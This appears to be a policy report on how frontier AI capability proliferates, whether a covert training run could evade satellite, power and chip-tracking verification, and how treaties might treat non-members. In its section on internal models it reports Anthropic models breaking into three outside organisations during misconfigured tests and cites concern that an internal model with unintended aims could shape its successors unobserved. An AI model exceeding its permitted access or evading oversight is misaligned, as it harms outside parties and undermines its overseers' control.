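The table below is this report's own synthesis. Each row is a way for a new holder to gain a capability. The table follows Cottier in classifying one step at a time, so a model that passes through several holders may need several entries.

| Route | New holder | Developer's consent | What others can see | Can it be reversed? | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed development | The developer | Does not arise | Little, apart from signs such as chip purchases or a large site | Partly, if someone finds it before copies leave | Chip supply, reporting duties and inspection |
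| Development outside a regime | A state or company that has not joined | Does not arise | Often a good deal, since the developer may announce it | Partly, if the developer agrees to join or stop | Chip supply and the terms of membership |
| Publication | Anyone who downloads the weights | Yes | The release, but little of the later use | No | Before release |
| Theft or distillation | The thief or imitator | No | Perhaps network logs for theft and request logs for distillation | No, though the holder may keep its copy private | Security of the weights and checks on accounts |
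| Misuse of hosted access | An account holder, who receives answers only | To the access, but not to the misuse | The provider's logs, though the purpose may be unclear | Future access can end, but past answers remain | When the user signs up and at each request |

Publication has its own row because it ends the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes release as a spectrum from fully closed to fully open. Zhang accepts the spectrum but separates models whose weights the public can download from all others.

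Regime membership should have its own row because it can determine who may buy chips. If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty article, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, would let parties sell AI chips to one another but not to non-parties. Its approach to chip-making machines is more cautious because a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw, as North Korea withdrew from the NPT, and its factories would keep producing chips for years. A classification by membership should therefore state the date it applies to, and a current member with chip factories may be a greater long-term concern than a non-party without them.

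### Hard cases

The LLaMA leak of 2023, in which users posted weights that Meta had shared with researchers, does not fit neatly into one row of the table. Meta did not consent to the posting, as in a theft, but anyone could download the files, as after a publication. The leak is best recorded as two steps. The first was Meta's sharing with researchers, although the table has no row for a developer who gives weights to selected recipients. The second was the posting, which was in practice a publication. The lack of consent still matters for punishing those responsible and for deciding how to share the next model.

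The same method works for a model that a government steals. A single "leak or theft" category would hide the difference between the theft and any later public leak. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a stolen model may later leak to the public, with effects all over the world, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that a state which has extracted secrets could guard them against further spread. For some time after the theft, the thief and the victim may both want the copy kept secure. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be valuable, since they consider the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction potentially far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower.

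A company in a member state may also publish weights. Its government belongs to the agreement, so the row for development outside a regime does not apply, but non-parties can obtain the model as easily as members. The publication row rightly advises acting before release, and the company's own government has most of the power to do so. When Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, there was no common international standard, and one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

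Whether the member state has broken the agreement depends on the treaty's text, so the table cannot settle it. If the agreement forbids transfers to non-parties, as the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon States to hand over their bombs, publication might count as a transfer to everyone. If the agreement covers only training, the government has not broken it. Drafters should decide this before the first case arises. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one possible rule, an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

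Training spread over many small sites is harder to classify. Kembery describes DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind method that trains parts of a model in separate places. A DiPaCo model with parts of 150 million parameters each predicted text as well as a conventional model of 1.3 billion parameters, and took 45% less time to train. To stop such a project, a government might have to act against 256 organisations in different countries. In 2024 such projects were a distant prospect. Akash, a marketplace for scattered computing power, offered 85 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, while a middling AI company might own 5,400.

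However many sites it uses, a project is undisclosed development if its participants are required to report it and don't, and it belongs in the second row if they announce it from countries outside an agreement. In either case, scattering the work makes the suggested interventions less effective. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and special hardware on site. Inspectors would still have to know where the data centres were. The column for the new holder also becomes uncertain, because each participant might keep only part of the model and there might be no single organisation in charge.

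Finally, a hacking group working for a government may use an ordinary commercial account. The provider sees the requests, so this is misuse of hosted access, and the provider can close the account without knowing who is behind it. The group's identity matters later, when the victim's government has to choose between a criminal prosecution and a diplomatic protest. Under Resolution 1540, a group acting with a state's lawful authority would not be a non-state actor. Chan warns that attackers may disguise where an attack came from, and proposes a direct line between the United States and China to clear up such confusion. He also expects malicious users to look for the least restrictive system in either country, so closing one account may only send them to another provider.

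### Where the table fails

The first two rows overlap because a non-party can also keep its programme secret, and the table gives no rule for choosing between the rows. Recording both facts is better than inventing a rule, because secrecy calls for detection while non-membership calls for bargaining or pressure. The row for theft and distillation combines two routes that have little in common except the lack of consent. They need different defences, since guarding a server doesn't stop someone from imitating the model through a paid account, and account limits don't stop an insider with a portable drive.

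Some kinds of spread have no row in the table. For example, a company that belongs to every relevant agreement and reports its training openly may catch up with the leader. This is horizontal proliferation, and may be the most common kind, even though nobody has hidden, stolen or published anything. A row for it would be easy to add, but the "where to intervene" entry would be harder to write because most governments want their companies to compete.

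The table also misses capabilities that appear in a model after people already have it. Kembery cites an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that better prompting and similar techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the cost. If somebody publishes such a technique, thousands of people who already downloaded a harmless model may then have a dangerous one without receiving new weights. Kembery prefers the image of a high-water mark to that of a frontier because older models below the mark can still become dangerous. An official using the table would have to treat the technique itself as what was published.

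The rows also don't show how much harm a transfer could do. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. All ten would fall under "publication". The *International AI Safety Report* records broad agreement that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much the release adds to the risk from closed models and existing technology. That requires measuring the particular model, and the answer may change when a better one comes out.

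## Could an advanced AI programme be kept secret?

A state would find it hard to hide a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips for three months. A run a hundred times smaller would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and outsiders would probably miss it. Whether a state can keep a programme secret therefore depends largely on how much compute it takes to develop a dangerous capability, and that amount falls every year.

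The owner of a project that breaches an agreement has to conceal the site, the chips and the staff. A company can also keep a model secret without breaking any law, by training it in a well-known data centre and using it only internally, so that nobody outside learns what it can do. Satellites cannot show this, so outsiders depend on what the company is required to report.

### The size of a secret training run

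A large training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's AI law, would need about 32,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to finish in ninety days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would need about 1.3×10¹⁹ operations a second. The H100, which researchers commonly use as a unit of computing capacity, can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume that each does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

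*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses about 150 MW. On those figures, 32,000 chips draw about 42 to 48 MW. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same 90 days needs about 320 chips and under 0.5 MW.

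| Training run | H100-class chips | Power | What a satellite image would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | Cooling plant that stands out |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW | Cooling plant near the limit of reliable recognition |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW | Nothing unusual |

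A secret programme could do the largest training run with a quarter of the chips by spreading it over a year, but the model would then arrive nine months later. Newer chips do more computation for the same power, so using them would make all of these sites smaller.

### Signs that could reveal it

Satellites can photograph a country without its consent, and a data centre looks different from a warehouse mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this equipment becomes less conspicuous at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual. With 1,000 chips, the operator can use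 air-cooled units like those on supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW limit from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

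Finding a site is harder than recognising it in a picture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps large data centres, studies them mostly through satellite images, permits and company statements, but must first know about a site. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that many smaller ones, below 100 MW, could add up to a lot of compute. The 45 MW run falls in that range. Epoch AI also cautions that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using the chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on company statements.

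An operator could try to hide a cluster's heat under water. Teague and colleagues examined a cluster of 100,000 H100s in sealed pods on the seabed, about 35 metres down, the depth used by existing commercial pods. They calculate that a current of 0.17 metres a second could keep surface warming to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. In nearly still water the surface might warm by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when the heat mixes into a shallower layer. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant produced about 5,900 MW and released its hot water at the surface.

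Listening for the pods works somewhat better. Their transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor could detect this from roughly 5 to 20 km away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would still need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source. They would probably have to enter the suspected state's territorial waters to get close enough.

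The ships building an underwater site would be easier to spot than the finished site. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables required. Commercial ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can be used to look for ships that switch theirs off. Ships would also have to return for repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Technicians fix many such faults by replugging or cleaning a connector, which would be very hard to do on the seabed. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better with a mine or a building disguised as a factory.

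A data centre disguised as another kind of building would still draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, and an electricity company could notice this in its records. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also draw steady power, and investigators need the electricity company's help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is few enough to check one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden site of about 0.1 MW would also be among millions of ordinary commercial customers, and a test that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would produce thousands of false leads.

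A state can avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government with such reactors might power a large site covertly. A private company would find this much harder.

Chip purchases are better evidence of a secret programme when the chips are new. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors at their factories could record each new one and follow it to its destination. Records of chips already sold are incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to small, legitimate owners, but a million chips would be enough for about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once,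 or 3,000 runs of 10²⁴.

National totals are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip China has obtained by any means, and compares the result with an estimate of what Chinese models need. Analysts who have to estimate a whole country's stock this way are unlikely to notice a few hundred missing chips.

Large projects also need many people, any of whom might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction workers and suppliers' staff. An informant can reveal the purpose of a run in a legitimate data centre, which a satellite can't. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence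 agencies rather than from its own inspections.

A government can reduce the risk of informants by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. AI may also do more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could inform. Baker and colleagues expect some people would still be needed, including managers and those who build and maintain the data centre. They think an inspectorate would hear more from employees if it met them regularly in person, accepted anonymous reports and paid rewards, but the meetings would require the suspected state's cooperation.

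Avoiding one kind of detection often increases exposure to another. An underwater site is hidden from satellites, but only a few companies know how to build one, and someone there may report it. A project spread over many small sites avoids conspicuous buildings but needs chips and connections for all of them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI, an American research institute, is promoting its own draft agreement to halt advanced AI development, so it has a stake in that conclusion. Baker and colleagues are less confident about inspections and satellite images in this case, though they think chip tracking and informants could still work.

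### How falling compute needs help a cheat

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

The site then shrinks from 32,000 chips to 320. It falls below the satellite limit much sooner, because going from 45 MW to 10 MW takes only a 4.5-fold improvement, or about 16 months at a threefold yearly gain.

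The rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months.

| Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year | Until 45 MW becomes 10 MW | Until 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 4.8 times | 1 year | 2.9 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 1.5 years | 4.7 years |
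| 13 months | 1.9 times | 2.4 years | 7.2 years |

In an older estimate for image recognition, efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, the hundredfold fall would take almost nine years. Both estimates describe past progress, and Kembery warns that progress may reach a ceiling. But even at the slowest rate estimated for language models, a treaty that relies on satellite images would have only a few years before a once-conspicuous training run became easy to miss.

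A government could respond by lowering the legal compute threshold each year. Draft agreements set their strict training limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A lower threshold would bring more companies and universities under inspection, but it wouldn't make a small hidden site easier to find.

How much a small secret site threatens security depends on whether the danger lies in a fixed capability or in a lead over others. If a model as capable as today's could help someone build a biological weapon, it could still do so when training it takes only 320 chips. If governments mainly fear that a rival will secretly get ahead, a small site is less worrying, because the same improvements also help developers with 32,000 chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They would use it to oversee the most advanced models,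 so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

Governments could gain more time for this by limiting chip production or expensive experiments on more efficient methods. Limits on research would need their own inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check them and puts detecting covert projects first. Such projects could be harder to find than secret training runs, because a small team can test many ideas on few chips.

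### Proposals for verification

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early and influential proposal for checking training runs without publishing their contents. Chips would occasionally record the weights they were training. A developer would declare how it had trained its models, and inspectors would sample chips, compare their records with the declaration and rerun parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, so Shavit also proposed tracking them from the factory.

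Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to establish that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that no large hidden clusters exist. A cheat will look for the check that is easiest to defeat, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

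| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare a site's activity with its declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
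| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other states may be unable to check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but those that rely on equipment need years of work. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. If inspectors found a similar flaw in AI chips after installation, they might be unable to repair it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could avoid this expense by adding separate taps and sensors to existing machines, but precise measurements might require one device for every chip.

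The most direct technical answer to hidden clusters is a chip that stops working properly unless an inspectorate regularly renews its licence. Anyone who hid such chips could not use them for long. Whoever controlled the licences could also shut down another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Existing chips without the feature would remain usable.

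Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This keeps inspectors away from ordinary businesses and universities, but it also excludes the 320-chip run. Even a system that met all their goals would therefore become less useful as training came to require less computing power.

*Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a similar arrangement for known sites, with special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified facility that can analyse confidential data. Iraq's secret nuclear work went on beside buildings that inspectors regularly visited, which shows the risk of relying on known sites alone. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention goes to preventing violations at sites already under control. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as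 the compute threshold falls. But if inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to find those that existed when the agreement began, which would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody deliberately concealed them. They can't rule out that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would stay hidden, though they consider one of 100,000 difficult to hide. The 32,000-chip run falls within that range. They did not study concealment in depth, and they set aside the legal and political obstacles to inspection.

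No verification scheme will give complete certainty, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws this lesson from the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when American and Soviet leaders couldn't agree on how many inspections were enough. Their figures were political judgements, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement might likewise cover only large training runs.

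### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually finish a model some time before selling access to it, and may never release it. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company can use its best model to speed up research on the next one, so the gap between what it has and what the public knows may widen. If the model is pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, it could influence its successors while few people are watching. A company or small group could also gain great economic or political power before a government noticed.

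Companies have a commercial incentive to release good models, which limits this secrecy. But that incentive weakens if a model is worth more when used for internal research, or if its owner considers it too dangerous to sell.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. One of the models was internal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It affected outsiders even though customers had no access to it, and the public learned of this only when the company reported the breaches.

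California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use of AI models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others. The state may therefore learn about an internal model's risks without the public knowing, but it receives no summary if the developer hasn't assessed those risks.

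New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. It also requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Even so, an incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal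 processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used a model only for its own research could argue that it had nothing to report.

Outside evaluators working inside a company could see such a model earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. These promises are voluntary, so they create no legal duty to tell a government anything. Their value will depend on whether the evaluators can examine a model as soon as staff start using it and report a danger without the company's permission.

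## What can an agreement do about developers outside it?

An agreement on AI binds only those who accept it. A developer may be outside one because its government never joined, or because the company itself declined to sign a voluntary commitment. A government can address the second case by passing a law that covers every company on its territory. Treaty members cannot legislate for a foreign state, so they can only make it worthwhile for that state to join, limit what it can buy, or threaten it.

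### Companies that do not sign

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six American companies signed an accord at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) describes voluntary commitments, without legal force, to internal controls and outside auditors. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer.

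A company may sign one commitment but not another. Meta signed a commitment in Washington, but in July 2025 it had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

The AI Act applies to Meta's models in Europe even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Companies that sign get a recognised way to show that they comply, while Meta has to show it by other means. The White House accord has no federal statute behind it, so a company that stays out has no duties under it, and one that signs and later leaves risks little except its reputation. State laws such as California's SB 53 still apply in both cases. An accord like this may show which duties companies find workable, but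 only a law would bind companies that stay out.

### Four kinds of pressure on states

The mildest way to deal with a state outside a treaty is to reward it for joining. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the United States once planned a similar offer for AI chips. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Under the rule, 18 allies could buy advanced chips without limit, while 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau could expect a refusal.

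Each remaining country would by default receive 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing capacity in American export rules. That is about 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A government that gave satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice that amount. The offer was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

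Limits on trade with non-members are a stronger tool. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and to stop exporting to them starting in 1993. Non-parties could be exempted if the parties found that they were following the treaty's limits anyway. A fund set up in 1990 also paid developing countries' costs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It is hard to establish how much of this success was due to Article 4, since cheap substitutes for the chemicals were appearing at the same time.

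An AI agreement could stop non-parties from buying chips and stop their companies from selling AI services to members. The sales ban would hurt a developer that depends on foreign customers. It would do little against one that publishes its weights, because downloads do not pass through customs.

Suppliers can also agree among themselves, without a treaty, to refuse a buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began this way after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its members later agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear-weapon States that put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. In September 2008 the group exempted India after the United States pressed it to do so. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT, but it promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspection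 and continue its pause in testing.

One can read the Indian exception as proof that a cartel can win concessions from a state that will never join. It also shows that an outsider with a large market and powerful friends may eventually get the benefits of membership without accepting the main obligation. China is at least as important a buyer of chips as India was of reactors.

Coercion includes sanctions, sabotage and force. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international ban on AI far more capable than humans. He suggests that members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies. He leaves out military action, and nuclear history gives some reason to do so. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but this did not prevent the covert programme that inspectors uncovered a decade later.

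### A treaty built on chip supply

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that follow an international agency's safety rules. He takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material or processing equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon State without IAEA safeguards. Members could reassess an excluded state if it came into compliance.

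The agreement would grow out of existing export controls. Governments would first give every advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. They would then record each change of owner and audit chips at random. Later chips might contain features that confirm their location, limit how many can work together, or require several parties to approve their use. Finally, members would use these tools to support the agency's inspections.

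Few states would have to join for controls on advanced chips to work, because the companies that control the main steps in making these chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also argues that outsiders cannot rely on a stockpile, because chips fall behind newer generations within years or even months. The controls would not affect most chip trade, since they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

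He expects governments that regulate their own developers to have a selfish reason for enforcing the agreement. A country that offered computing power without rules would be a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and regulated countries would not want to supply a competitor that undercut them.

The argument about stockpiles holds for a developer that wants to keep up with the leaders, but old chips will eventually be enough to reach any fixed level of capability. China is a bigger problem. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the general US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. The agreement would then leave out the country with the strongest developers outside the United States, and rely on denying them chips.

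### A treaty with military enforcement

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 assumes the opposite, that the United States and China would lead the coalition together. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one-twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At $30,000 each, 16 H100s cost less than half a million dollars, so the limit would affect many universities and small companies.

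The two limits fit together. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the owner of an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the banned amount after

10²⁴ / (16 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6×10⁸ seconds,

or about five years.

Parties could not sell AI chips to non-parties. But a ban on new sales would not be enough to enforce such a low limit, because about 320 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in ninety days, and many countries already have that many. The draft therefore permits "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is pursuing dangerous AI development. These range from trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans to cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Parties would have to limit harm to civilians and would agree not to treat protective actions as acts of aggression.

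Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The UN Charter allows force against such a state only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. If the United States and China both wanted the agreement, they could ask the Council to impose the agreement's main duties on all states, as Resolution 1540 did with duties to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Russia, France and the United Kingdom would also have to refrain from using their vetoes.

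A stricter compute limit requires harsher treatment of outsiders. Belfield's agreement can rely mainly on refusing to sell them chips because it covers training runs that need tens of thousands of new chips. MIRI's draft is meant to stop runs that an outsider could carry out with equipment it already owns, so members have few options besides persuasion and force.

### Deterrence without members

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on rival superpowers threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, rather than on membership of an agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.

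To reduce the danger of a wider war, the paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to prevent an attack by mistake.

Deterring AI development is harder than deterring the use of a nuclear weapon, which everybody would notice, because AI progress is gradual and a company may not release its best model. A rival would have to judge from outside when a project had become intolerable. If it waited too long, a strike on the data centre might achieve little, since the developer could have stored copies of the weights elsewhere. Striking too early would mean attacking another great power over a commercial product. Covert sabotage does not deter a target that mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, and a target that recognises the attack may retaliate.

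Supporters can reply that great powers would consider sabotage anyway, so it is safer to agree on the steps beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the United States and China, whose largest projects are easy to find. It is weaker for smaller countries, which could seldom retaliate if sabotaged, so deterrence would not be mutual. A project with a few hundred chips might also escape attention.

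### Unfairness and the move to domestic chips

Critics of the NPT object that it permanently divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Belfield expects the same complaint about his agreement. However, the NPT's division depends on whether a country had a bomb before 1967, which it cannot change, while a country could adopt an agency's safety rules at any time. Whether outsiders would accept this as fair depends on who writes the rules, which in his plan would mainly be the chip-producing countries and their allies.

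States that feel excluded from an agreement may also turn to a rival organisation. In November 2025 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. A country that could get models and chips through a Chinese-led organisation would have less reason to accept conditions from an American-led one. Western members might then have to offer more than permission to buy chips, such as the kind of help the Montreal Protocol's fund gave developing countries.

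Denying outsiders chips may also encourage smuggling, domestic manufacture and more efficient methods, all of which Horowitz and Kahn expect to weaken chip controls. Belfield argued in 2024 that existing export controls already gave outsiders the same incentives. Most assessments at the time found that smuggling was fairly small, and he expected a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain to take years, if not decades. Even if he is right, each year of denial gives Chinese buyers more reason to support domestic manufacturers.

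The excluded state can retaliate too. China controls much of the supply of several minerals that chip-makers and other manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November 2026. Any plan to deny chips to China has to allow for mineral shortages if China retaliates.

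### The American rule on rented chips

No treaty has yet tested these ideas, but an American rule in force since 19 November 2026 comes close to doing so. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China or Macau, but it did not state whether renting counted.

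BIS (2026) described the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Its main terms, as set out in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), are these:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there.
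- The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones that share work.
- Chips already installed abroad come under the rule if the operator later uses them for such a customer.
- Operators who were serving these customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, is excluded if the company files a notice with BIS.

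Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers intermediaries, such as a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company. Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten warns that if the data centre will not provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

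The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. The table compares this limit with two others, again assuming that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Limit | H100s | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored group of chips in MIRI's draft | 16 | 5×10²² FLOP |
| Rented capacity without a licence, November 2026 rule | 750 | 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
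| One country's default allowance, 2025 Diffusion Rule | 50,000 | 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP |

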